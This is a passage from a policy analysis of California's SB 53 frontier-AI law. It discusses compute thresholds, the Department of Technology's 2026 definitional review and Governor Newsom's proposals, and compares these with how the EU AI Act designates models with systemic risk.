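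The clause is easier for outsiders to check, but by less than it seems, because it depended on what a developer could reasonably have expected. Outsiders can measure a released model's performance with benchmarks, but they still have to guess what its developer knew before training.

The transparency report that SB 53 requires for each frontier model must include details such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it need not include training compute. The public therefore has to rely on outside estimates, which for some models differ several-fold. Legislators could easily have avoided this weakness in the present threshold by requiring developers to publish the total, at least for models close to the threshold. Anyone could then see which models were near it, though not whether the totals were correct.

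A better-designed capability test could do well on most of the criteria. For example, the Department could choose ten benchmarks, publish the exact test conditions, and cover any finished model whose average score reached a set minimum. The rule would be simple, and outsiders could repeat the tests on any released model. Developers would have less advance notice, since they could not be certain whether a model was covered until training was over.

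That loss would matter less under SB 53 than it would have under SB 1047, which imposed security measures and a safety protocol before training began. Most of SB 53's duties concern models that already exist, and the transparency report is due only at release. The law's criterion is also whether developers can tell before they "train or deploy" a model, so a test between training and release would partly satisfy it. The main difficulty would be cheating, since a developer could train a model to fall just short of a known score. Scott Alexander had this risk in mind when he defended leaving the benchmarks unnamed.

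Of the clause's features, the fixed date fits SB 53 least, since models at the 2024 level were far from the frontier by 2026. The Department would have to raise the minimum score every year to keep covering only frontier models. If legislators wanted to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, as the Senate staff had intended in 2024, they would first have to change the goal the law sets for the Department.

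### The first review

The California Department of Technology began its first review in 2026. On its consultation page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it invited anyone to comment on the three definitions through an online form and offered information sessions on how to do so. It said it would review only comments received before 1 June 2026.

Respondents could not include confidential or proprietary information, and the Department reserved the right to publish the responses with their authors' names. These rules favor openness but limit what the Department can learn. A developer that wanted to show that 10^26 was the wrong number would have had to use evidence it was willing to make public. The companies with the most useful evidence are those that know exactly how much compute their models took, and many keep that figure secret.

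The Department has apparently not published a draft, any recommendations or any of the responses. The state's register of official reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filing as of August 2026. It gives due dates for every year from 2027 to 2039. In early December, the Department had less than four weeks before its first report was due.

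In November, outside experts were also still working on the question of which companies SB 53 should cover. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how to carry out the law, lists this among the early choices that will affect how California manages risk for years. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author, had co-led Newsom's working group. The report also notes that New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. If California changed its definition and those states did not, a developer could be covered in one state and not in another.

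Newsom proposed much stronger duties in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), an announcement of 18 November. He recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and use, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. The Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, prepared the recommendations with four outside experts. The announcement's summary does not propose new definitions.

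Under these proposals, the definitions would matter less for the baseline standards, because every AI company would have to meet them, including those that stay below 10^26 operations. But the definitions would matter more for the independent oversight of "powerful AI models" that the announcement also calls for, because the state would need to decide which models those are. A poorly chosen threshold does limited harm when it determines who publishes a report, but it would do more if it determined which models the state could order a company to shut down.

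Newsom's term ends on 4 January 2027, three days after the Department's report is due, so any change to the definitions will depend on his successor as well as on the Legislature.

### Recommending changes or making them

Training methods improve faster than the Legislature can update the definitions, so a recommendation that was right when the Department made it would be out of date when it took effect. If the Department reports on 1 January 2027, a legislator can introduce a bill that winter, the Legislature can pass it by September, and it would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. SB 53 followed the same schedule in 2025. In the year between the report and the new law, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall by a factor of three on the low-end estimate used earlier and by a factor of ten on Epoch AI's best guess.

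Urgency bills can take effect at once, but they need a two-thirds majority in both houses. The Department could also allow for the delay by recommending a number for the following year, or a formula that changes the number annually, which the Legislature would have to vote on only once.

Updating the definitions by regulation would have been faster than by legislation, but still slow. California agencies normally have to give the public at least 45 days to comment on a proposed regulation and then submit it to another state office for legal review. The process often takes most of a year. SB 1047's section on updates did not exempt the Government Operations Agency from these steps, and it added a vote by the Board. However, the agency would have had to produce a number every year, and it could have worked on the next one while the current one was in force, whereas the Legislature can ignore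 the Department's report indefinitely.

The case for leaving the decision to legislators is that the definition determines who has duties at all. Under SB 1047, unelected officials could have exposed a company to large penalties by changing the threshold. Dean Ball objects to vague laws because the result depends on whose discretion prevails, and the same objection applies to broad rulemaking powers. The Attorney General is elected, which partly answers the objection to the July draft of SB 53, but one office would still have written the definition and enforced it.

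Limits on an agency's power can address much of the remaining concerns. SB 1047 gave regulators a narrow power to change two numbers and specified what those numbers should achieve. Only legislators could change the floor that protected small companies, which was a weakness because the floor was the part of the definition most likely to need lowering.

SB 53's arrangement is more democratic on paper, but the bill's history suggests that industry may be able to block changes in practice. Industry opposition got the Attorney General's power removed in the summer of 2025, and the same groups can oppose a bill to lower the threshold. They may not always want to leave the threshold alone, however. If the number of models above 10^26 operations grows as projected, companies behind the frontier will want the threshold raised, while safety advocates will want to cover efficient models below it. Each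 side could then block the other's bill, leaving the 2023 number in place.

The law has no penalty for missing the deadline. A court could perhaps order the Department to deliver an overdue report, but it could not make the Legislature vote on one. The risks of a late report or legislative inaction are tolerable for a law that mostly requires companies to publish information. If California adopts the mandatory standards that Newsom has proposed, the argument for a limited rulemaking power will be much stronger, because failing to cover a dangerous model will have worse consequences.

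### How the EU designates a model

Under the European Union's AI Act, the government can apply a capability-equivalence test without asking developers to apply it to themselves. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties, if the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

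The Commission can start this process on its own or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's number of parameters, the size and quality of its training data, its training compute, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

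The EU rules and the Californian clause would treat DeepSeek-V4-Pro differently. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold, so if the estimate is right, the presumption does not apply. Under the 2024 clause, DeepSeek would have had to forecast, before training, whether the model would match the 2024 level. The model scored 149.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, well above that level, so the clause would have covered it. In Europe, DeepSeek would not have to make this forecast, and the Commission could test the finished model and compare it with the leading ones, which scored about 161 in the first half of 2026. The case for designation on capabilities alone would be weak, but the Commission could still designate the model for its reach if 10,000 European businesses had registered to use it.

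The comparison with "the most advanced" models most naturally means the most advanced at the time, so the EU's standard rises over time. The complaint that the Californian clause would cover ever more ordinary models therefore doesn't apply to it. The drawback is that a model that would have counted as high-impact in 2024 may not be designated in 2027, even though it is just as able to help someone cause harm.

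The EU AI Act gives developers several ways to contest their status. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue in that notice that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission has designated a model, its developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the developer can ask again six months later. It can also challenge a designation in the EU's courts. SB 1047's clause had no equivalent procedure, and a developer unsure of its status would have had to wait for the Attorney General to sue.

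The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks, for example in response to improvements in algorithms or hardware. Under the Act, such a change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Under SB 53, by contrast, the definitions change only if California's legislature acts.

Designation takes more work than a rule that applies automatically, because officials have to find each model, test it and defend the decision. They also have to be willing to use the power. The Commission had apparently designated no model this way by the end of 2025, and under the Act as passed it could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.
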